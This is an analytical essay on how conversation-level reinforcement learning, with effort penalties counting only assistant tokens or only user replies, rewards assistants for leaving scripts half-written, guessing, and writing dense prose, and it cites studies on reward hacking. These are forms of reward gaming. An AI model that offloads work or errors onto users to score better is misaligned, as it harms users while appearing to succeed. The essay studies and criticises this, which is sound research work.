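# How Charging an AI Assistant Only for Its Tokens, or Only for User Turns, Shifts Work and Errors onto Users

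## How conversation-level training puts a price on effort

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text in response to text. A developer first trains such a model on a very large amount of text, then adjusts how it behaves as an assistant, partly by scoring its output and reinforcing whatever scores well. Developers often score a single answer. Some researchers now score whole conversations, rewarding the assistant for completing the user's task and subtracting a penalty for the effort the conversation took.

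Both the user and the assistant spend effort on a conversation, but the penalty may not count both. If it counts only the text the assistant generates, the assistant can score better by writing less and leaving the rest of the job to the user. If it counts only the messages the user has to send, the assistant can score better by guessing what the user meant instead of asking. Both effects follow from fairly simple arithmetic, but we first need to define a few terms.

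### Tokens, turns and replies

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The tokens an assistant generates, called assistant tokens, include visible tokens, which the user reads, and hidden tokens, which the user never sees. Many models use hidden tokens to reason at length before they answer, and some use them to write drafts that they discard. OpenAI bills its customers for hidden reasoning as output, just like the answer itself, so even a two-line reply can be expensive.

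*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) counts a user's message and the assistant's response together as one turn, while other papers count each message separately. A penalty on user turns depends on how often the user has to write again, so the convenient unit is the user reply, meaning a message the user sends after the opening request. The penalty applies to each user reply, so someone who asks for a recipe, gets it and leaves adds no penalty.

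Users have to reply because their opening requests leave things out. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*. In their model, the user opens with a request *u*₀ and holds further task information *z*, such as requirements and goals, which the assistant never sees directly. The assistant may be able to predict some of *z* from the request. It can learn the rest only from what the user writes, either in answer to a clarifying question (one asked before acting, to learn what the user wants) or in a complaint about a draft.

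### Simulated users

Conversation-level training requires many conversations, including repeated attempts at the same request, and people are too slow and too expensive to supply them. Researchers therefore use a simulated user, a second language model that has the details the assistant must find out. Zeng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter simulated user on mathematics, coding and writing. Their simulated user answers questions and comments on drafts using reference material that the assistant cannot see, but in mathematics it never reveals the answer.

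Simulated users tend to be easier to work with than people. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested one fixed agent on a benchmark in which it handles requests with software tools. It succeeded in 63.6% of its interactions with real users, and in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. Those models learned to be helpful and explicit, and they behave the same way when playing a user. This difference also affects training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several assistants that differed only in the simulated user they practised on, then had 283 people compare them. Practice against a model that was only told to act like a user produced an assistant that beat its untrained original 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. Practice against a model fine-tuned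 on real users' messages raised that to 58.1%.

A simulated user can look up a customer's file or write the missing half of a program without taking up anyone's time. The time and effort that a question or an unfinished draft would demand of a real person therefore affect training only if they worsen the final result or the designer has included a term for them in the reward.

### From a score to a habit

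Under a reward for single answers, a clarifying question does badly, since it contains no answer. Wu and colleagues blame this for assistants that respond passively to vague requests. A conversation-level reward waits until the conversation is over and scores the whole of it, so a question gets credit for the better result it led to. In its general form:

**reward = task score − price × charged cost**

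The task score measures whether the final result is right. In coding, it might be the share of tests that the program passes. The charged cost is whatever the designer chooses to count, and the price is the amount of task score deducted per unit of that cost. Zeng and colleagues use this form with a price of 0.01. Their charged cost combines the number of user turns with the length of the visible messages on both sides, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a conversation can lose at most 0.01 points.

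There are good reasons to include some penalty for effort. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, studied real people working with AI agents and found that travel-planning sessions in the same top quality bracket ranged in interaction cost from 854 to 60,324 weighted tokens, a 70-fold difference that a task score does not measure. When Zeng and colleagues trained a version of their assistant without this penalty, every writing conversation reached the six-turn limit.

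Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, turns the reward into behaviour. Zeng and colleagues use a common variant called group-relative policy optimization, which works like this:

1. The current model holds several separate conversations on the same request. It picks its words partly at random, so the conversations diverge: in one the assistant asks a question, in another it goes straight to an answer.
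2. Each conversation receives one reward, computed at the end.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the model so that what the assistant wrote in the above-average conversations becomes more probable, and what it wrote in the below-average ones less so.

Over many requests, behaviours that tend to score higher than the alternatives become habits, even if the assistant isn't trying to keep its penalties low. Training also adjusts only the assistant's text, not the simulated user's, so the user's work affects the result only to the extent that the reward counts it.

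Step 3 makes a small price more powerful than it looks. Suppose that three conversations all complete the task, with charged costs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At a price of 0.01 their rewards are 0.998, 0.996 and 0.994. The mean is 0.996 and the standard deviation 0.002, which gives advantages of +1, 0 and −1. Three conversations with no charge at all and task scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 would produce the same three advantages. So a low price stops cost from overruling correctness, but where the conversations tie on correctness, cost decides between them at full strength. (An algorithm that skipped the division would give the price only its face value.)

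### Who bears which cost

The provider, the company that runs the model, pays for computation. User effort is broader, covering all the work a conversation requires of the user, including work done after the last message. A designer who wants to penalize the assistant for that effort must rely mostly on the record of the conversation, which is incomplete.

| Cost | Who bears it | What the conversation record shows of it |
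|---|---|---|
| Computation | Provider | All assistant tokens, visible and hidden |
| Reading | User | Visible tokens |
| Typing | User | Number and length of user replies |
| Waiting | User | Nothing, unless it has timestamps |
| Looking things up | User | Only the answer that comes back |
| Finishing the task | User | Nothing, if the user does it elsewhere |
| Repairing errors | User | Only repairs made through the assistant |

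The provider pays to generate each visible token, and the user spends time reading it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $40 per million output tokens for one of the strongest models on sale, so 1,000 tokens cost the customer 4 cents and presumably cost the provider less. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and put the average adult's silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, 1,000 visible tokens, or about 750 words, take a little over three minutes to read. For someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, that is about a dollar, or roughly 25 times the price of the tokens. The ratio is rough because people skim and code does not read like prose. A hidden token costs as much to generate, but the user only waits for it and doesn't have to read it.

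Typing is slower than reading, so Imai and colleagues count each token the agent writes as half a token written by the user. They call this weight an approximation and report that their main conclusions also held under other weights.

Evidence on the remaining rows comes mostly from people at work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) labelled screen recordings of experienced programmers at intervals of about ten seconds. When AI was allowed, the programmers spent 4% of their time waiting for output and 9% reviewing or cleaning it up, in addition to the time they spent writing prompts. Most of them reported making major changes to the AI's code. The trial is better known for finding that AI slowed these programmers down by 19%, but that finding is out of date. METR (2026), the research organisation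 that ran the trial, now thinks developers are probably faster with AI, though selection effects in its newer data keep it from saying by how much. How the programmers spent their time is a separate question from whether AI made them faster overall. METR also notes that some developers now work on an unrelated task while an agent runs, which makes waiting harder to price, because a minute of it may burden them much less than a minute of reading.

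Office workers report a heavier load. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes a survey of 6,000 digital workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They estimated that AI saves them roughly 11 hours a week, and that they spend more than six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the study, also notes that people spend time gathering the files and documentation the tools need. I would not rely on the exact hours, because they are self-reported and the AI company Glean sponsors the institute that published them. But like the recordings, they indicate that checking and repair are a substantial part of using an assistant.

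### Four ways to write one script

The comparisons below use an invented example with made-up figures. A user asks an assistant for a short script to clean up a file of customer records. The records contain dates such as 03/04/2026, and the user does not say whether the day or the month comes first. The assistant cannot tell from the request, but the user can find out. The assistant might behave in any of four ways.

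| Behaviour | Assistant tokens | User replies | User minutes | Chance of a right final result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ask once, then write the full script | 900 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Write half and tell the user to fill in the rest | 300 | 2 | 12 | 0.95 |
| Guess the format | 850 | 0 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Ask four open questions | 500 | 4 | 9 | 0.95 |

The last column is the task score for the script as it stands when the user first runs it on the real records. The half-finished script scores 0.95 because the user has completed it by then, and a capable user's half works as well as the half the assistant would have written. The user spends most of the 12 minutes finishing it. The four open questions ("How should the script treat dates?") lead to a similar result, but here the user works out much of the design while answering, which leaves the assistant less to write.

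With the guess, the user spends 1 minute reading and has a 40% chance of needing a 15-minute repair, for an average of 1 + 0.4 × 15 = 7 minutes. Six in ten users spend 1 minute and the other four spend 16. The repair comes after the script has run, so it doesn't raise the 0.60, and it happens outside the conversation, so the row shows no user replies. The 1 minute of reading assumes the user skims, since 850 tokens of ordinary prose would take closer to three minutes at Brysbaert's average rate. The first row assumes the same skim and adds a minute for the user to check the date format and answer.

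Three of the four behaviours have the same task score, 0.95, and the guess scores lower. Which of the three training favours therefore depends on which column the penalty counts.

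## What counts as shifting a cost, and what is only saving one

If the assistant writes only half of the date-cleaning script, it saves 600 tokens, but the user spends ten more minutes on the task. Cutting 600 tokens of padding from a complete script also leaves the user less to read. Both changes lower a penalty on assistant tokens equally, so a definition of cost shifting has to include the effect on the user.

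### The definition

Let *S* be the task score, *a* the number of assistant tokens and *u* the user's effort in minutes. A one-sided penalty charges for one party's contribution and leaves the other's free. With such a penalty on assistant tokens, at a price *p*, training maximises

**R = S − p·a**

The value of the conversation to everyone involved is

**V = S − k·a − m·u**

where *k* is the real cost of a token and *m* the real cost of a user minute, both converted into units of task score. Now take two ways of handling the same request, and write Δ for the difference that switching from one to the other makes. The switch shifts cost if Δa < 0 and Δu > 0, meaning that the assistant generates less and the user does more. The shift is wasteful if

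**m·Δu > k·|Δa| + ΔS**

so that the added user cost exceeds the saving in tokens plus any gain in the task score. Training rewards the switch whenever ΔS + p·|Δa| > 0, and the user's effort does not appear in that condition.

For the half-written script, ΔS is zero, so training rewards it at any positive price. At the prices used earlier, $40 per million tokens and $20 an hour, the switch saves 2.4 cents of computation and uses $3.33 of the user's time. One minute of the user's time is worth about 8,300 tokens. A cheaper model or a better-paid user would raise that number.

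Pricing tokens more accurately doesn't correct the reward. Even if *p* equals the real cost *k*, R still exceeds V by m·u, the cost of the user's effort.

The definition compares two behaviours, so the verdict depends on what the assistant could have done instead. It also requires estimating Δu, which is the hard part in practice. Zeng and colleagues count the user's replies and the length of those replies separately, because the assistant's visible output does not show how much the user must contribute. They leave out conversations that end at the first turn, reasoning that these require no input from the user. This also leaves out users who take half a script and finish it alone, who type no reply but still do work.

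In the opposite case, the penalty applies to *u* but not *a*, so training maximises S − q·u for some weight *q*. A switch then shifts cost if *u* falls and *a* rises, and the shift is wasteful if k·Δa > m·|Δu| + ΔS. Because a minute of the user's time is worth thousands of tokens, a shift is wasteful only if the agent uses thousands of extra tokens for each minute it saves. For example, it would be wasteful for an agent to spend 50,000 tokens ($2) searching a disk for a fact that the user could have typed in a minute (33 cents).

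Actual penalties on user turns charge for only one part of *u*, the number of user replies. The assistant can therefore lower the charged cost by raising the rest of the same user's effort. Guessing the date format removes one reply and adds five minutes on average, mostly repair. This is still cost shifting in the general sense, which is lowering a charged cost by raising an uncharged one, although one person bears both. (The guess also lowers *S*. If the user later repairs the script, the same mistake turns up as a lower score and again as repair minutes, and anyone working out V should count it once.)

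### Brevity, failure and division of labour

Brevity is a real saving when it lowers *a* without raising *u*. At the average reading speed given earlier, a user reads about 320 tokens of prose a minute, so cutting 320 visible tokens leaves the user worse off only if the missing text causes more than a minute of extra work. Cutting hidden tokens may shorten the user's wait, and it doesn't hurt the user unless it makes the answer worse.

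A total token count combines hidden and visible tokens, so it can conceal a small shift in cost onto users. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a study in which people worked with an assistant before and after it was trained to ask better questions. After training, hidden reasoning fell by 1,551 tokens a round, visible output rose by 131, and the results came closer to the study's reference. The drop in hidden tokens looks like a saving, but users have to read the extra visible ones. That takes about 25 seconds, which is worth 14 cents at $20 an hour, while the net saving of 1,420 tokens is worth under 6 cents at the price above. Counting only these two items, the change shifts cost onto users, and it is wasteful unless the better result (or time saved elsewhere in the conversation) is worth at least 8 cents a round. I would guess that it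 is, but the drop in tokens isn't enough to show that.

A drop in quality differs from cost shifting because it lowers the task score, *S*. If the assistant writes half the script and nobody finishes it, the script fails its tests, *S* falls sharply, and training discourages the behaviour as long as the loss exceeds the price of the tokens saved. The task score doesn't detect cost shifting because either the user does the missing work before anyone measures the result, or the tests don't cover that work, as with instructions for installing the script. In training, a simulated user can do the missing work without the assistant being charged for it.

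Not every shift is wasteful. Suppose the user knows the date format and can type it in ten seconds, which costs about 5.6 cents, or 1,400 tokens. If the assistant would otherwise use 5,000 tokens looking for clues in the file, and might still get it wrong, it should ask. The user does more work, but that work costs less than the tokens it saves. The definition does not favour an equal split. *The division of labor in communication* (2018), a study of how speakers and listeners cope when they can see different things, makes a similar point about people. Many divisions of the joint effort are acceptable, and no single one is the rational standard. An adult talking to a child, for instance, may expect to do more of the work.

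### Four hard cases

When only the user can answer a question, asking it can save them time even though they have to stop and type. Asking about the date format instead of guessing cuts the user's total time from seven minutes to two and raises the task score, so it shifts nothing onto the user. The result changes if a wrong guess would be quick to fix. Asking which of two similar fonts to use takes the user half a minute and prevents a mistake that takes five seconds to undo. If the answer was already in the file, asking saves the assistant some reading by giving the user more work.

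Imai and colleagues ranked sessions by quality minus interaction cost and compared the top and bottom quarters. In the top quarter, 44% of agent turns were probes, which ask something to clarify or redirect the work, against 27% in the bottom quarter. Users in the top quarter made 0.22 repairs per session, against 0.83 in the bottom. This fits the view that an early question saves later repair, but the data are observational and the ranking itself favours short sessions. Both groups averaged 1.81 agent probes per session. The top quarter's share of probes is higher because its sessions had fewer turns.

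The second case is a request that the user run a command on their own machine. If the assistant has no access to the machine, it would otherwise have to guess the command's output, so a minute of copying and pasting is often worthwhile. If the assistant does have access, the same request shifts work onto the user with almost no justification. Handing over a single command saves few tokens, because the assistant has to write it either way, so a token penalty gives little reason to do it. Handing over a whole diagnosis ("find out which package is broken") can save thousands of tokens, so the incentive there is real. However, some users prefer to run file-deleting commands themselves, because doing so gives them control over the machine. If the task score omits that benefit, the request will count as wasteful under the inequality even though the user would not consider it so.

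Summarizing a 6,000-word report in 300 words cuts the user's reading time from about 25 minutes to a little over one. Using 300 words instead of 600 saves the user 1.26 minutes, but if the shorter summary omits something the user needs, the user has to read the whole report. The shorter summary is therefore a saving if it raises the chance of having to read the report by less than 5 percentage points (1.26 minutes out of 25.2), and a shift if by more. The 400 tokens saved are worth about three seconds of the user's time, so nearly every shift here is also wasteful. If the user never notices the omission, no effort shifts, and the damage shows only in a task score that tests what the user learned.

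For Imai and colleagues, whether a tutor wastes a student's effort by withholding the answer depends on the chosen outcome. A hint is shorter than a worked solution, and the student works for ten minutes on something the tutor could have supplied at once, which seems to fit the definition of waste. If the aim is learning, though, the quality measure should capture retention, transfer to new problems or independent problem solving, and a higher *S* then makes up for the student's effort. That effort still belongs in *u* because some of it, such as deciphering a confusing hint, teaches nothing. This is hard to apply in practice because retention shows up weeks later, while a conversation-level reward is assigned when the conversation ends.

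Effort may contribute to the result outside education too. In the same data, sessions with more interaction tended to produce better work when people were writing up related research (a correlation of +0.55) and worse work when they were making a chart (−0.48). These correlations can't show that the extra interaction caused the difference, but they give some reason to doubt that the same length penalty would suit both tasks, and the paper warns against applying one uniformly.

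### Least collaborative effort

The idea of adding up both parties' effort comes from the psychology of conversation. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that speakers and listeners minimise collaborative effort, meaning the work both do from the start of a reference to its completion. Earlier theories held that speakers look for the shortest phrase that will do. A speaker who puts more care into the first phrase usually leaves less to repair afterwards. Speakers often settle for an imperfect phrase anyway, because they are short of time, the perfect phrase would be too complex to take in, or they don't know what the listener will understand.

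In their experiment, eight pairs of students worked with an opaque screen between partners, each of whom had the same 12 abstract figures. One student, the director, described the figures in order so that the other could arrange a matching set. Each pair did this six times. In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure. By the sixth, they used 8 words and about one turn. For example, "A person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" had become "the ice skater". The longer exchanges in the first round made the shorter ones possible later. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

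*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides the effort into eleven costs. The costs of formulating and producing an utterance fall on the speaker, those of receiving and understanding it fall on the addressee, and the other seven, including the cost of delays, fall on both. Clark and Brennan stress that people accept more of one cost to reduce another. The formula for V applies the same accounting to an assistant and its user.

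It is less clear that people behave this way. In *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Davies (2006) analysed recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route on a map. A careful speaker first asks "Do you have a burnt cottage?" and then gives the direction, while a riskier one just says to go left past the burnt cottage. This is the same choice as asking a clarifying question or guessing. Davies found that low effort was associated with poor routes, that high total effort was not associated with good ones, and that pairs did well when both partners put in similar effort. She concludes that people mostly minimise their own effort, sometimes at the expense of the task. In *Least collaborative effort or least individual effort*, she adds that a shorter utterance is not necessarily easier, and that changes which appear to save effort often make more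 work for one participant. The fall from 41 words to 8 is therefore weaker evidence about total effort than it looks.

Even if the principle holds for people, it does not automatically carry over to a trained model. Two people in a conversation share the delay when something goes wrong, so even a selfish speaker has some reason to avoid a misunderstanding. A model bears none of the user's delay, so any pressure to save the user's time has to come from training. Also, one person's minute counts roughly as much as another's, while a user's minute counts as much as thousands of the assistant's tokens, so minimising their combined effort would usually mean having the assistant do most of what it can do reliably.

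The principle also leaves out any effort made after both parties accept that they understand each other. Much of the user effort at issue here comes later, as when a user types "thanks" and then spends an hour finishing or repairing the work. Acceptance is also an unreliable sign of understanding, since Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that listeners feel pressure to accept what they hear and sometimes feign understanding.

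### Paying for one task out of several

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study how to pay a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics argue that this leads teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing.

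Their sharpest result concerns a home contractor. The contractor can spend attention on things nobody can measure, such as courtesy and care over detail, or on finishing by a deadline, which the homeowner can measure. Assume that the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured care. The argument then goes like this:

1. If the contract pays a bonus for punctuality, every hour moved from care to punctuality raises the contractor's pay and costs the contractor nothing extra. All the attention goes to punctuality and the job is worthless.
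2. If the contract pays a fixed sum, the contractor still works up to the point where work stops being agreeable, and is indifferent about how to divide those hours. The homeowner can simply ask for a sensible mixture.
3. The fixed sum is therefore the better contract, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

In less extreme cases the bonus should shrink without disappearing. When the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all, the best rate of pay for task 1 is

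**α₁ = B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂**

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, C₁₂ is how much harder task 2 becomes as effort on task 1 rises, and C₂₂ is how quickly task 2 becomes harder as effort on it rises. The more the tasks compete for attention, and the more the unmeasured one matters, the lower the bonus. Carried over to an assistant, brevity is the measured task and sparing the user is the unmeasured one. The advice would be to set a low price on tokens, perhaps zero, whenever the reward cannot include the user's effort.

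That advice works poorly with group-relative training. When conversations tie on the task score, even a tiny charge favors one over another as strongly as a large charge would. Successfully shifting work or errors onto the user leaves the task score unchanged, so a low charge barely protects the user. Only a charge of exactly zero removes the pressure in those ties.

Charging nothing for tokens or turns also causes a problem. The fixed sum works for the contractor because people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as asked, which Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume. A trained model has no such willingness, only the habits left by earlier training. Without a charge, nothing in the reward discourages it from padding its answers or prolonging the conversation when the task score stays the same.

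The cause of the distortion differs too. The contractor neglects detail because hours spent on punctuality make further hours more tiring. An assistant does not get tired, but under a token penalty it earns reward by leaving work undone, so the conflict with the user's interest is more direct than in the original model. However, a designer who can describe a burden that the reward omits can add it and train again, which few employers can do. Much of the original mathematics deals with risk, because workers dislike uncertain pay, but risk has no obvious counterpart here.

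Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the model to AI. They give each aspect of quality a true weight *w* and, if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight *r*. The system then behaves as if it were maximising a total in which an evaluated aspect has weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unevaluated one has weight (1 − λ)w, where λ is how far the evaluation drives behaviour. They prove that a system with a fixed budget of effort never puts more than the ideal amount into unevaluated aspects, and usually puts in less. This result doesn't require the system to want to cheat. The term (1 − λ)w represents whatever concern for the user the system has already absorbed, which is similar to the contractor's unpaid effort.

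The proof is weaker evidence of cost shifting than it first appears. It has no experiments, and it assumes a fixed budget, whereas a token penalty reduces the assistant's total effort as well as changing how that effort is divided. It also doesn't model a user who might do the neglected work. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort spent on an evaluated aspect can benefit an unevaluated one. For example, a complete script that passes its tests saves the user work even if the assistant isn't rewarded for saving it. This benefit disappears when a shorter answer can reach the same score with the user's help.

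## Charging only for assistant tokens: dense and unfinished answers

A price on assistant tokens favours a shorter answer whenever the user's help can bring the result up to the same score. Getting from that incentive to an assistant that really does leave work undone takes four premises:

1. User labour can replace assistant tokens, so the user is able to do what the assistant left out.
2. The task score credits the final result, whoever produced it.
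3. The user does the work and does not refuse it.
4. Training finds the cheaper behaviour.

If all four hold, training shifts cost onto the user in the sense defined earlier. Suppose the price is 0.2 points of task score per 1,000 assistant tokens. The four ways of handling the date-cleaning script then come out like this:

| Behaviour | Task score | Token charge | Reward | User minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
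| Write half and leave the rest | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 12 |
| Ask four open questions | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 9 |
| Ask once, then write the full script | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Guess the format | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 7 |

Three of these behaviours usually end in a working script, and the reward ranks those three in the reverse of the order the user would choose. (The four open questions come second because extra questions are another way to offload work.)

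Writing half a script and asking once have equal task scores, so any token penalty gives half a script the higher reward. At 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens, the difference is only 0.006 points. But if the training algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, a group of three successful conversations, one of each kind, receives advantages of about +1.1 for half a script, +0.3 for four questions and −1.3 for asking once, at either penalty rate.

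### Whether the user can and will finish the work

A programmer can write a missing function, but a patient who asks what a blood test means cannot supply the missing half of the explanation, so leaving it out makes the answer worse without shifting the work to anyone. A simulated user may also be more capable than the people it stands in for. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the simulated user in training had four times as many parameters as the assistant, and a model that size could probably finish a script that many real customers could not.

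A designer can avoid crediting the assistant for the user's work by running the tests only on the assistant's own code. If half a script then scores zero, its reward is −0.06, and writing half beats asking once only at prices above about 1.6 points per 1,000 tokens, eight times the price in the table. Training on single answers works this way by default, because no user finishes the work. Zeng and colleagues did something similar in mathematics, using a simulated user that never reveals the answer.

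This reply to the argument works well for large omissions but less well for small ones. Suppose one function handles a rare date format that only 2% of the tests cover. Leaving it out loses 0.02 points, so at a charge of 0.2 points per 1,000 tokens, the omission raises the net score if the function is longer than 100 tokens. Stricter scoring also misses omitted work that no test covers, and it doesn't discourage answers that are complete but hard to read. It would also penalize some sensible divisions of labour, such as a tutor giving a hint.

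Real users do push back on an assistant's work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 90.5% of the episodes, the agent wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did not damage the system. Only 9.33% of the episodes had a resolution recorded in the log. The agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49% of those resolved episodes, and the developer took over in 5.52%.

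The study counts an episode only if the developer objected in writing, so these figures leave out users who finish the job without comment, for example by filling in a missing function. Tang and colleagues think the takeover figure is probably too low for the same reason.

A user's refusal to accept an unfinished answer is also a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because a penalty on assistant tokens doesn't count the user's objection. Suppose a complete answer takes 900 tokens and the assistant writes only 300 of them. If the user replies "write the rest", the assistant produces the missing 600 plus 50 of preamble, for a total of 950. Leaving out the 600 tokens still lowers the average penalty unless more than 92% of users object.

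Users who give up are a much bigger problem for the assistant, because it then loses the whole task score. At 0.2 points per 1,000 tokens, delivering half a script scores worse than asking once if more than about 13% of users abandon the task. At 0.01 points, the threshold falls to 0.6%. A low charge therefore protects the user, but only if the simulated users sometimes give up, and the ones Phan and colleagues tested were more helpful and explicit than real people. The thresholds also assume an algorithm that compares raw rewards. Many groups would contain no abandoned conversations, and if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the half-finished script's advantage in those groups would not shrink with the charge.

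### Dense wording

An assistant can also save tokens by packing the same content into fewer words. Nearly every user can understand the denser text with extra effort, and a complete answer passes its tests however hard it is to read, so stricter scoring does not prevent this. The best evidence that models learn to write this way in training comes from Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*. They first measured how models write, then trained a small model under a length penalty to see whether its wording changed.

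For the measurements they collected text from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The models held 120 casual conversations and 45 coding sessions with a simulated user, and wrote 980 school essays. Clark and colleagues then counted features that earlier psychological research links to difficult reading:

- rare word sequences
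- long distances between words that depend on each other
- relative clauses that drop "that", as in "the book the professor wrote"
- stacks of three or more nouns
- verbs made from nouns, as in "calendar it"
- inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as when a conversation "is eating its own tail"

Most of these save words. The alternative to "calendar it", for instance, is "put it in your calendar".

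Clark and colleagues made two comparisons. One was with human writing: film subtitles for the chats, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for the coding sessions, and 2,934 highly rated student essays. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more inanimate subjects of this kind and more rare word sequences than the student essays did. The chat and coding settings had no human baseline for those two features, and the essay writers were in grades 6 to 12, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between a teenager's prose and an adult's. In conversation, most of the models also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than the film subtitles did.

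The other comparison avoids that problem. Clark and colleagues used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps roughly the same meaning but replaces the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, there was an easier way to say the same thing and the model did not use it. Most of the difficult features became rarer, especially in chat and coding. Translation software tends to produce common phrasing, so these features would probably become somewhat rarer in human writing too. However, their frequency changed little in text from the small Llama models and the untuned version of Olmo, another open model. Within the Olmo family, the effect grew from the untuned model to the instruction-following one to the reasoning one, which suggests that something in later training is responsible.

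These measurements cannot identify a length penalty as the cause, since companies do not publish the rewards they use. The training experiment is more informative on that point. Clark and colleagues took Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. The reward was

**R = correct × well-formed − λ × tokens**

where the first two terms are each 0 or 1. Most of the events allowed two correct sentences that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The reward accepted both. Clark and colleagues tried four values of λ (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), each with three random seeds. The lowest positive price is 50 times higher per token than the one in the table above, but the answers are much shorter. A 15-token sentence would lose 0.15 points, close to the 0.18 that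 the full script loses.

They ran every combination with and without a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities drift away from those of the original model. With neither a KL penalty nor a length penalty, the model used the short form anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the seed. With any length penalty, it almost always used the short form, whatever the seed. For the two constructions with an optional "that", the share was over 98%. People are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, so the trained model was dropping it where readers most need it.

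With the restraint, the preference grew more gradually. For two sentences with equal task scores, the paper derives where training should end up:

**log(odds of short form after) = log(odds before) + λΔ/β**

Here Δ is the number of tokens saved, and β, the strength of the restraint, was 0.04. A model that starts at 50% should reach 56% at λ = 0.01 and 92% at λ = 0.1.

The formula is not specific to grammar. For the half-written script at 0.2 points per 1,000 tokens, Δ is 600 and λ is 0.0002, so the odds of writing half rather than asking once would rise about 20-fold. At 0.01 points, they would rise by only 16%. A small charge therefore has a mild effect if the designer also uses a restraint of this strength and does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Clark and colleagues left out that division to avoid inflating tiny length differences. Without the restraint, the formula has no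 solution and the preference keeps growing throughout training.

The habit spread only partly to other constructions. The model also dropped "that" in phrases absent from its training, such as "sure that" and "so that". Clark and colleagues tested four unrelated pairs of constructions. Only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the restraint. In another pair, the original model already preferred the short form ("all the cookies" over "all of the cookies"), so that preference could not increase much. This is reasonable evidence that a length penalty can change grammar, but much weaker evidence that it produces the whole dense style of the frontier models.

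Clark and colleagues also did not time any readers. They inferred difficulty from the linguistic features, and shorter text also takes less time to read. Suppose an assistant compresses 400 tokens into 300. At 238 words a minute, the reader saves about 19 seconds if their speed stays the same, and loses time only if the denser prose cuts their speed by more than a quarter. Dropping an occasional "that" would hardly slow them that much. A page of stacked nouns and unexplained abbreviations might, particularly if the reader has to ask for an explanation. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the creator of a translator for "Claudish", a nickname for Claude's style, describes users repeatedly asking agents to explain themselves in simpler language. This evidence is anecdotal, but each time users ask, they have to write another message, wait for the reply and read the explanation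 again.

Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, has offered a different explanation for the style. He attributed it to heavy training in mathematics and code and to training in which models wrote technical explanations for other AI models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model that learns to write for a reader with a much larger working memory than a person's will produce text that people find too dense, even without a length penalty. The two explanations are compatible, because in both the reward leaves out the human reader's effort. But dense prose alone does not prove that a model was trained with a length penalty, since Kernion's explanation could also account for it.

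Kernion also said that the more a model trains on mathematics and code, the more its developer needs to reward concise explanations that people can easily follow, and that Anthropic had struck a better balance in Claude Opus 5.5. Clark and colleagues' measurements support this. They found that Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on the difficult features in 19 of 21 comparisons, with clearly separated confidence intervals in eight. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports a separate analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which compared articles on 9,974 topics. Opus 5.5 scored 0.052 and Opus 5 scored 0.064 on Graphite's measure of how far a model's word choice departs from human writing. Text that resembles human writing isn't necessarily easy to read, but developers do seem able to reduce dense wording.

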